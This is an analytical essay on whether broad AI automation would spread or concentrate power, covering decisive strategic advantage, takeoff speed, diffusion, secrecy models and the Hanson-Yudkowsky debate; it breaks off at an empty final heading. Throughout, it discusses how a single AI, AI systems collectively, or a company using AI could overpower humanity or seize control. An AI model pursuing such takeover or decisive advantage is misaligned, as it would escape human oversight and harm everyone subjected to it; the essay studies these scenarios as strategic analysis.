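# Would economy-wide AI automation spread power or concentrate it?

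## What a decisive advantage is and who might hold it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what might follow if one project built a machine far more capable than any human before its rivals could. Some researchers now picture broader automation, in which AI takes over ordinary work in factories, offices and mines across much of the world and output grows many times faster than it does today. Power might then spread, because many companies and countries would own part of the automated economy, or it might concentrate in whoever started slightly ahead.

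Under Bostrom's definition, an actor has a decisive advantage when it has "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. The "other advantages" can include money, territory, soldiers and allies. But a company with most of the world's AI revenue doesn't qualify if a government can still send in the police, nor does the country with the strongest army if a rival can answer an attack with nuclear missiles. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale writes that to overcome a nuclear-armed rival, an actor must remove the rival's ability or will to strike back, or protect itself from the strike.

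### Having the power and using it

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises a chapter in which Bostrom asks whether a project will gain a decisive advantage, enough to let it dominate the world, and, separately, whether it will use that advantage to form a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already defined the word as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and territory. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify.

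The usual example of a decisive advantage is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's retelling of Bostrom's chapter, reports that the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations agency would have controlled atomic weapons and no great power could have vetoed penalties for cheating. Stalin saw that the Western states would outvote the Soviet Union, and the plan failed. pimpale quotes President Eisenhower, who later dismissed preventive war because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

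It is doubtful that the United States could have taken over the world. One reader of KatjaGrace's summary objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have led it to send its troops further into Europe. The episode is a better example of restraint than of a proven decisive advantage.

According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom explains the restraint by saying that human groups dislike risking everything on a gamble and fear splits in their own ranks. A majority that crushes a minority sets an example that its own factions could follow against one another. He also points to the lives, money and public support lost in conquest. Bostrom expects these concerns to restrain an AI system less, because it might accept a risky bet and would have no factions to manage. The claim about factions assumes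 that all copies of an AI would act as one, which is disputed.

pimpale would rather fold willingness into the definition. On this view a weapon that its owner would never fire, even in retaliation, hardly gives an advantage at all, and the same weapon can be decisive for one actor and worthless to another. A plague that spared only a chosen few might suit a terrorist group; no democracy could use it. The point about differing actors is a good one, but there is a cost to merging the two ideas. A government that would never use such power can lose an election or fall to a coup, and its successor inherits the means. Bostrom's separation keeps that danger in view.

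### Four possible holders

Bostrom's original candidate for holding a decisive advantage is a single AI system powerful enough to overcome everyone, including the people who built it. The system could be one machine or many running copies (instances) that follow one plan.

A company could also hold the advantage, through AI that remains under its leaders' control. Many people might build such a system while very few control it, and KatjaGrace notes that Bostrom distinguishes between the two groups. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) warn in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that the leaders of the most advanced project might use their AI to stage a coup, turning a company's lead into control of a state.

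A country starts with an army, a territory, courts and the right to tax, none of which a company has. A bloc of allied countries has more of all these, but only as long as the allies stay together.

AI systems as a group are the hardest holder to picture. No single system would dominate, but together they might outweigh humanity. Bostrom allows for something like this, since a singleton could arise if all advanced agents came to share the same basic values, and it could contain many different independent members. KatjaGrace argues that all the instances of an AI could be worth far more than the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still confer no decisive advantage, because different people would control different instances. A developer might sell versions of its model to thousands of organisations, each of which adapts it to its own ends. In some sense that AI has taken over the world, but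 it is working for much of society. To hold a decisive advantage, a group of AI systems would need a unified purpose as well as great total ability.

### Takeoff, explosive growth and diffusion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom considered takeoffs as short as minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now think such short takeoffs are very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new leading model takes about three months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a better-known recent scenario. Its takeoff goes from the full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

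The length of takeoff matters because leads are usually short. In the historical cases that Bostrom collected, the front-runner was between a few months and a few years ahead. A six-month lead would matter little in a twenty-year takeoff, but a project with that lead would finish a one-week takeoff before its rivals began. pimpale concludes that a slow takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely, since several projects would be advancing at once. It doesn't rule one out, though. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a sudden takeoff is sufficient for a decisive advantage but not necessary. On Sotala's account, a modest edge in one ability could be enough where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered diseases, provided the attacker can afterwards rebuild what it needs to run.

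Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% a year. At that rate the world economy doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty years at 3%, which is closer to the recent rate.

The argument that AI could bring this about rests on returns to scale, which describe how output changes when all inputs grow together. If doubling every input doubles output, an economy that reinvests a steady share of its output grows at a steady rate. If output more than doubles, returns are increasing, and each doubling of the economy comes sooner than the last. In Davidson's reading of long-run history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up over thousands of years. This loop broke from about 1880, as richer societies had fewer children, and income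 per head in the leading economies has since grown at a fairly constant 2% a year. AI could restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into chips and robots much more easily than into people. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

Increasing returns affect power as well as wealth. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large. In Forethought's simplest model of accelerating growth, with no trade and no copying, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The American economy then starts with a growth rate eight times Britain's, and the ratio of their sizes increases without limit.

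Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others, makes a decisive advantage harder to hold. It can happen through sale, copying, leaks, spying or independent discovery. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt what others had already worked out. Forethought notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. In a guest note to Katja Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers diffusion normal for new technology. The inventor usually sells or leases it because it is worth more when more people use it, and a small group that keeps it secret must out-research everyone else.

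The same argument can succeed for one holder and fail for another. Suppose that larger economies grow faster and that secrets don't leak. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could not pull away alone, because the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so that bloc could pull away. A company would start much further behind. Forethought imagines a firm with a monopoly on leading AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has some $400 trillion. The firm would have to double its holdings nine times before a rival matched its AI.

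Relaxing the assumption about secrets changes the ranking. A company can decline any sale that would give its methods away. A bloc has the advantage of size, but discipline is harder for it because it has to restrain thousands of competing firms, each of which would profit from selling abroad, and hold several governments to the same policy.

### Two pictures of the transition

The path AI takes from its present abilities to transforming the world affects who owns the result. In one picture, the decisive events happen inside a data center. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and develop better training methods, which produce AI systems that are better at research. This feedback loop runs on chips that the developer already has. People often describe this picture as "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.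 The rest of the economy might look much the same until late in the process.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett offer a rival view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They expect AI to take on a growing range of ordinary tasks in every industry, with research only one use among many. They estimate that research spending accounts for about a fifth of past growth in American labour productivity. They also argue that software research alone would soon run short of chips for experiments, and that making more chips takes a whole industrial economy. They call the outcome a "general automation explosion", which would be hard to miss because waves of job losses would come before the explosive growth.

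Davidson and colleagues assess who would gain power from each feedback loop by asking who owns the inputs it needs. If better software is enough to keep AI progress accelerating, power lies with the owners of existing chips and algorithms, most of them American, and one company could end up far ahead. If progress also depends on better chip designs, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence. If it also depends on building more chip factories, so do miners, builders and power producers in many countries, including China and the Gulf states. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, they give very rough odds that AI progress would accelerate of about 50% with software alone and about 90% with software, chip design and chip production combined.

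The two pictures can also follow one another. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a burst of software progress fades after roughly a thousandfold gain, and years of slower industrial expansion follow. A developer could come out of the burst with a large lead but need the rest of the world's factories to use it.

Events since 2025 have strengthened the case that the research loop matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on that estimate. It forecasts that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have automated researchers in 2027 that it would rather keep than all its human ones. But one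 company's speed shows little about how far ahead it is, because its rivals may be accelerating too. The forecasters also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the trained model itself.

Broad automation doesn't guarantee an even spread of power. The growth that Epoch AI expects comes from increasing returns to scale, which also let a larger economy pull away from a smaller one when technology doesn't diffuse between them. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses the term in its title for an early lead that compounds until a follower can no longer contest it.

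Suppose that AI does the work in every industry and world output grows by 30% a year or more. The question is whether any AI system, company, country or bloc would then become able to overpower all the others combined. Being very rich or very strong would not be enough. One of them might gain this advantage early, during a burst of research before factories matter, or late, after a small lead has compounded for years. Even if none does, AI systems taken together could still become more powerful than the people who own them.

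## The case that broad automation spreads power

People who expect power to stay divided rarely doubt that AI will be enormously productive. They doubt that anyone could keep the product to themselves. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gives a short version of their argument before attacking it. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Innovations are many and small. Even the best project makes only a small part of the world's discoveries, so it can't out-invent everyone else combined.
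2. Developers sell what they make, spies and departing staff carry secrets out, and competitors copy the rest. Rivals therefore stay close behind the leader.
3. AI needs chips, electricity, factories, raw materials and, for a while, human labour. Many parties own these things, and whoever has the best AI must pay them, so trade shares out the profits.
4. If a front-runner starts to pull away all the same, the others can form a coalition against it.

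If the argument is right, no AI system, company or country would be able to overpower the rest. That would not guarantee that everyone is equally rich or that people stay in charge. Matthew Barnett, who defends the argument today, thinks humans may become fairly powerless compared with AI systems while keeping their property and legal rights.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The argument took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself to enormous power.

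Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools that help it make better tools, keeps the improvements private, and becomes productive enough to take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could speed up the work of improving computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hardly anyone has had a better head start on such a general technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

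Hanson gave more evidence in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that in every academic field, the most-cited papers collect a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives improved in jumps from about 1800 on, but the biggest jumps made up little of the total gain.

This is decent evidence that progress comes in small steps, but weaker evidence that many separate parties must take them. Engelbart couldn't copy his staff, whereas a developer with automated researchers could run thousands of them in its own data centers and find the small insights there. Small steps can also come quickly. In the same interview, Hanson relied on steady progress when he guessed that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long.

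Hanson also listed the conditions that determine how far ahead a winner finishes. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when the first to arrive can easily seize and defend something valuable. It narrows when firms buy from one another, leak information, share standards or own stakes in each other. He thought leaks had become more important over time. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, while farming and industry left far more room for others. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he thought was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

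In Yudkowsky's view, the benefits of an AI's improvements to itself would mostly build up within that AI. The AI designs of 2008 had so little in common that if two systems had each learned what an apple is, neither could read the other's form of that knowledge. An AI could rewrite its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system built differently.

Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always begin with many incompatible styles and then settle on a few standards, after which people who share their work beat loners who start from scratch. He expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating "content", its many small parts, and only a little through changes in "architecture", its basic design. Even if a project found twenty deep insights that each doubled its system's effectiveness, he thought the resulting gain of about a millionfold would be nowhere near enough for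 an unnoticed project to overtake the world. The dispute therefore depended on how many powerful insights about architecture remained to be found, and how fast one project could find them.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has been entirely right. The leading language models now share a basic design, the transformer, and methods pass between companies, as Hanson expected. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and developers have made a lot of progress by doing roughly that. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability before it could improve itself, and said in advance that such an outcome would count against him to some degree. His larger prediction is about what happens once AI systems can do AI research without people, and smooth progress up to that point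 doesn't settle it.

They also disagreed about how much a small group would depend on outside supplies. Hanson reposted parts of a 1999 essay in which he complained that futurists underrate how much people depend on one another. He argued that a small group could take over the world only if its field advanced without outside help and progress in that field alone were enough. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not have let even the Soviet Union conquer the world, because making more computers like it takes a chain of chip factories. But he thought a factory that could build nearly anything, including copies of itself, might have done so.

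Yudkowsky therefore expected races to become less stable as competitors brought more of their manufacturing and research in-house. In one of his examples, a state develops working digital copies of human researchers a day before its rivals do. If the copies think ten thousand times faster than people, they can do about 27 years of human thinking in that day. But the example assumes that molecular factories already exist, and he said he didn't believe in the scenario as a forecast. Where a new chip factory takes years to build, a one-day lead in research gives a much smaller advantage.

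Yudkowsky then described three ways the technology might develop. Progress might be so even that nobody pulls away, whether or not competitors share. It might be steep enough that a leader pulls away unless competitors share. Or it might contain cliffs, discoveries so large that whoever makes the next one can take over even if everyone has shared everything until then. He thought AI had cliffs. Hanson answered that people can treat any big technology as a total war, and that expecting others to do so can bring the war about. He said the claim that AI was steeper than everything before it needed an unusually good argument, and that he hadn't yet heard one.

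Yudkowsky raised an objection that the four premises don't address. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs together won't race ahead of humans. Software can adopt improvements that a biological brain cannot, so people in an economy of AIs would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to damage those institutions by robbing humans. His argument depends on whether strong actors prefer trade to conquest. Small innovations, leaks and shared supply chains limit how far one AI project can get ahead of another, but they give people no way to keep up with AIs as a group.

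### An industrial revolution at high speed

AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects new technology to spread by sale, gave the argument its best-known later form in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already bring growth almost as fast and weapons almost as powerful. By the time the extremely capable AI arrived, many competitors would have strong AI of their own, so the world would not be caught helpless.

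Kokotajlo heard Christiano describe this future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Changes that once took thirty years would take between about four months and three years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains Christiano's more exact test. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over a four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year, but he has put the chance that a one-year doubling comes first at about 30%.

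He also thinks the fast-growing economy would put a secretive company at a disadvantage. A company that hoards its inventions gives up income it could have spent on research and chips. If the whole economy doubled every few years, investors rich enough to fund a secretive project at the start would soon have far less money than the firms that had been selling all along. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and by then it would look more like a group of states than a company. Kokotajlo replies that a leading project might need outside funding for only a few years.

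Selling AI widely spreads the gains, but it keeps competitors close only if they can learn something from the product about how to make it. A company can sell a model's answers without releasing the model, much as Google lets anyone search without publishing how it ranks the results. Its customers would then get richer while its rivals learned little.

A slow takeoff may still be uneven, because the acceleration Christiano describes could happen across the broader economy or within one large firm. He also accepts that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and easily win a war, and that this could take less and less time as progress speeds up. His argument is much stronger against a lone company pulling far ahead than against a large state doing so.

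The Industrial Revolution gives the argument mixed support. Kokotajlo recalls that Britain tried to keep its new machinery at home and failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But he also describes a massive concentration of power in the few nations with the best technology, which carved up most of the world. Each of them could have taken far more if the others had not stood in the way, so the great powers did check one another, as the premise about coalitions would suggest. However, a balance of this kind protects those who are strong enough to take part in it, and it did not protect the people of Africa and Asia whom the same powers conquered.

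### Barnett's reference classes

Barnett, who with Ege Erdil argued that most of AI's value will come from broad automation, also uses reference-class forecasting. This method estimates how likely something is from how often it has happened in similar cases. He looks at the wealth of individuals, the power of nations and the revenue of companies. Each roughly follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have far more than the rest, but one holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. Barnett therefore starts from a low probability that a single unified AI agent could easily take over the world.

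He relies largely on Christiano, Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace to answer the objection that one AI might improve itself until it surpasses everyone else. He also doubts that copies of an AI would automatically act as one, and he expects trade to be more beneficial than war. Overall, he puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%.

A Pareto distribution can have a dominant holder, depending on its exponent a. The fraction of holders larger than size x shrinks in proportion to 1/x^a. If a is above 1 and there are many holders, even the largest has only a small share of the total, but if a is below 1, the largest usually keeps a substantial share however many others there are. Past data give an estimate of a for an economy in which people do the work. It could fall under strongly increasing returns, where size itself brings faster growth.

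Some of these classes are also better comparisons than others. Wealth is spread among individuals and companies partly because governments tax them, break up monopolies and stop them from raising armies. Those governments are awkward cases for Barnett, because a working state holds nearly all the organised force in its own territory. Nations are a better comparison, since there is no world government above them. Even for nations, the 80% threshold is doubtful. Small countries with better technology have repeatedly beaten much larger empires, so an actor might be able to dominate the world with far less than 80% of its wealth.

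Barnett's list omits Yudkowsky's favourite precedent, which is that humans overtook chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago, yet humans now decide whether chimpanzees survive. Hanson answered this in the posts he and Yudkowsky collected. Chimpanzees couldn't copy humans' useful genes, because genes can't cross between species, but people can copy each other's inventions. In the later interview with AI Impacts, he said that several modest changes to the brain probably produced language and culture, and that evidence of an important difference in architecture could change his mind. His answer applies well to rival developers, who can copy each other, but poorly to people, who can't copy an AI's improvements into their own brains. Humans also overtook chimpanzees without any one human ruling the others, so the precedent is a warning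 about AI systems as a group.

Power has become more concentrated over history, which weakens the argument further. For most of the past, nobody could have held 80% of the world's power, because no army could reach most of the world. Thousands of years without a world ruler are therefore poor evidence about an age of missiles and satellites. The useful record covers perhaps two centuries and a handful of great powers, and it begins with those powers dividing up the planet. That record is mixed, though, because the European empires later broke apart and no single state took them over.

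The historical record is still a reasonable starting point for judging whether a company could overpower the state above it, since none has ever come close. The record is short for large countries, and there are almost no cases to count for blocs or for AI systems taken together.

### How the type of explosion affects power

According to Davidson and colleagues, whether the premise about shared inputs holds depends on the type of intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI itself. They describe three types, which need different feedback loops, so the leader depends on other owners more in some than in others.

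A *software* explosion needs only better algorithms and training data, and each improvement lets the leading developer's existing chips do more or better research. The developer needs nothing new from its suppliers, so they can't slow it down by raising prices, favouring a competitor or refusing to sell.

How far ahead one company could get, and so perhaps how much power it could concentrate, depends on how much software improves when research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if software doubles more than once for each doubling of effort, and slows down if it doubles less than once. Davidson and colleagues report a central estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a ninefold range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where research effort rises in step with software quality, each doubling at 1.2 would take about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each would take nearly three times as long as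 the last, and the burst of progress would soon die out.

An *AI-technology* explosion also needs better chips. AI takes over research at firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Each round of improvement takes many months, because factories must adopt the new technology and then produce a stock of chips. The AI developer depends on other firms in every round, and those firms can sell the same chips to its competitors. This spreads power among companies and countries. But the chip-making countries that would gain influence are all American allies, so power could be spread widely among companies and still remain within one bloc.

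A *full-stack* explosion needs many more chips as well as better ones. Robots would have to mine the materials and build and run the factories, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Each round of expansion needs land, minerals, power stations and building permits, so more owners can bargain for a share and rivals have more time to copy. Davidson and colleagues suspect that authoritarian states may be better placed to expand industry quickly, so power could spread to more countries while shifting away from democracies.

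The argument in all three cases depends on who owns the inputs at the start. An owner keeps its influence as long as the leader needs its inputs. But if robots learn to build every part of the supply chain, a country with enough land and minerals could gradually stop needing foreign suppliers. Yudkowsky saw this danger in factories that copy themselves.

The explosions may also come one after another. In the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in designing chips and building factories. The developer would still need miners and factory owners, but it would have a huge technical lead when it bargained with them. If Barnett and Erdil are wrong that a shortage of chips would prevent such rapid software improvement, one company could gain its advantage before the many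 owners of the industrial economy had anything to bargain over.

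## The case that a hidden technical lead could be decisive

In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of many competing projects and an Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, without sudden jumps. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He worried more about an AI with bad aims inside the leading project taking over than about human conquerors. He hoped that a project in control of its AI might do no more than help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

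### From thirty years to four months

The argument starts from Kokotajlo's view that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. He uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and rates the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later. He writes that in a dogfight against planes 30 years older, only ammunition would limit the newer side.

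No great power ever got 30 years ahead of the others. But if technology moves ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 used to, so a three-year lead should be enough to be decisive. At a hundred times the speed, a lead of about four months should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that for much of human history even a 30-year lead was probably too short, which he takes as a sign that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up.

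That is some evidence that the necessary lead shrinks, but very little evidence that it shrinks in exact proportion. An attacker also has to build the weapons, move them and hold the ground afterwards, and faster research may not speed up those jobs equally.

One reader of the 2019 post argued that Germany would have failed because in 1939 it lacked the fuel and munitions reserves to finish a conquest, and the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep its army moving. The reader added that Tsarist Russia couldn't have sold Germany what the Soviet Union sold it until 1941. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, or rebuild its industry within a year or two and then conquer the world. The reader expected the tanks to run out of petrol first, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that this might be right.

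An aircraft maker sent back 30 years in time would lack the alloys and components that other firms make for it. An AI project would have the same difficulty, since its lead would cover only part of what it needs. It might have far more advanced software than its rivals but run it on the same chips, and have no factory able to build the weapons its AI designs.

A project's starting size matters too. As another reader pointed out, Kokotajlo based his 30-year figure on some of the largest countries on Earth, which already needed only a few doublings to outweigh everyone else. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. In the guest note to KatjaGrace's summary, Christiano similarly estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete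 the rest of the world. The biggest developers now spend far more, but a budget ten times larger removes only a little over three of the seventeen doublings.

Kokotajlo accepted that smaller actors should need a longer lead. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have taken over the world of 1920, and was less sure about the world of 1970. But he didn't think income was a good measure of how close anyone is to world power.

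### Keeping some discoveries secret

Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that one project could pull ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined, contrary to a common reply to his argument. In the model, each project makes discoveries at some rate and chooses whether to publish each one or keep it secret. Every project can use all the published discoveries plus its own secret ones.

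Suppose ten projects find ten useful ideas each per year. Nine publish everything and the tenth publishes nothing. After a year, each of the nine can use 90 ideas and the tenth can use 100. After five years the totals are 450 and 500. The secretive project has made only a tenth of the discoveries, yet it leads, and its lead grows every year. The gap grows faster still if having more ideas also helps a project find new ones faster, as it might for projects whose AI does research.

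The model depends on the company keeping its secrets. Kokotajlo argues that if research became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and spying would not speed up to match, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, but it was trying to seal off an entire economy for decades, whereas a single company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

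A project hiding its lead would also need funding. In 2019 Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, which was losing about a billion dollars a year. He pictured several leading companies "going quiet" early in the takeoff. Each would get huge investments or be taken over by its government, and would use the world's published research while keeping its own results secret.

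In his example, the leader starts a year ahead of the second-best project, and leaks and sales cut this to six months midway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of lead during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. At the slower end, the leader would fall far short of the 30-year mark he sets.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives further reasons why a company might keep its progress secret. It could use its best systems for its own research and sell weaker ones for income. It might also fear theft by a hostile state, face pressure from its own government to stay quiet, or want to avoid that government's attention. As a counterexample, KatjaGrace offers the inventor of writing, who could reasonably have expected it to radically speed up self-improvement, but would still have been foolish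 to hoard it in the hope of seizing power alone.

Christiano objected that the model leaves out trade. Most companies charge others to use their ideas rather than publishing them or keeping them secret. A project that refuses to sell its ideas has less money to buy what other projects have kept private, so it can end up with fewer ideas than an ordinary competitor. Kokotajlo's best answer was that a government could tax the whole AI economy and spend the money on a secret project. That project's funding would rise as others succeeded, without it having to sell anything. This answer works for states but much less well for companies on their own.

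He had two replies to the idea that the other projects would form a coalition against the leader. He thought AI research depended on a few gifted people talking face to face, which makes pooling it harder than ordinary trade. He also argued that a coalition that succeeded would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage. The first reply is weaker if Christiano is right that computing power, data and other software matter more than rare insights. The second is true of a tight alliance under one command, but a loose group that only denies the leader chips might stop the leader without being able to rule anyone itself.

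### The mistake

In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the central step of his argument because he had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. A calendar lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position.

Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. If the field finds 100 ideas a year and the rival can use them all, the rival is three years behind. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it only 0.3 years behind. The lead in time shrinks by nine-tenths, even though the leader has kept all its secrets.

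At first this does not seem to weaken the case, because Kokotajlo thought a leader would need only 0.3 years at the highest speed. His rule amounts to requiring a lead of a fixed number of ideas. If the industrial era produced ten ideas a year on this scale, a 30-year lead was 300 ideas, and so is a three-year lead at ten times the pace or a 0.3-year lead at a hundred times the pace.

But at ten ideas a year, a project that is three years ahead before the takeoff is only 30 ideas ahead. Once progress is ten times faster, those 30 ideas amount to a lead of 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 300 ideas that its rivals lack. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century, which nobody managed.

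He had been right that a project's lead in calendar time stays fixed in one special case, where every project makes all its own progress and shares nothing. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

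Suppose each project doubles its stock of ideas every year, and the leader has 800 ideas when the follower has 100. The follower needs three years to reach 800. By then the leader has 6,400, so its lead has grown from 700 ideas to 5,600, though the follower is still three years behind. Bostrom seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote, according to KatjaGrace's summary, that a project just behind the leader could be far inferior by the time the leader reached superintelligence.

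Now suppose that only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own staff and machines, and 90% are public. Kokotajlo likens this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If a leader that is 300 ideas and three years ahead gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public, it will be 400 ideas ahead after a year. But its lead in time will have shrunk to a little over five months, because a rival that gains 900 ideas a year could cover the distance in that time.

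### How large a share would be enough

A narrower claim survives, that the outcome depends on the share of all progress that the leading project makes and keeps to itself. Kokotajlo suggests that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough to give it a decisive advantage. He doesn't show how he got the number, but rough arithmetic makes it a reasonable guess. If the takeoff packs a century of ordinary progress into a few years, a leader that makes and keeps 30% of it gains about 30 years' worth of ideas that nobody else has, compared with about ten years' worth for a leader with 10%.

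This assumes that the leader's rivals keep no secrets of their own. If the second-best project makes 20% of all progress and keeps it secret, the leader's 30% puts it ten years' worth of progress ahead of that project, well short of what a decisive lead would require. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, several companies start keeping their progress secret at the same time, so the leader's share matters less than how far it exceeds the runner-up's.

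The review also lists forces that could lengthen a lead. A known front-runner attracts talent and investors, can lobby for rules that keep newcomers out, and may collect more data as more people use its products. Kokotajlo judged that these forces would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shortening.

Counting ideas has limits, because some ideas matter far more than others. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive and a two-year lead probably not, though it invites correction from anyone who knows the history better. A decisive lead in any other technology would have had to be much longer, at a time when the economy took about 20 years to double. So the lead needed may depend more on the technology than on the overall pace of progress. However, the United States did have a lead of almost exactly four years over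 the Soviet Union, and it remains doubtful whether it could have used that lead to rule the world.

A reader of the review drew a related distinction between a "tall" advantage, which is overwhelming in one important ability, and a "broad" advantage, which extends across many. Early progress on a new ability is often fast because the easy discoveries come first, so different projects may pull ahead in different fields. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many abilities, these leads might roughly cancel out.

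Automated research could raise the share of a developer's progress that it makes in-house. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing part of AI development to AI systems, and that this speeds up its work. If its rivals do the same, no company's share of the world's progress has to rise, but each would get less of its own progress from published work. Developers would then share less of what moves them forward, which brings them closer to the case where a lead measured in calendar time holds steady. In that case, a three-month lead would be worth 25 years of ordinary progress once research ran a hundred times faster.

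### Copying at human speed

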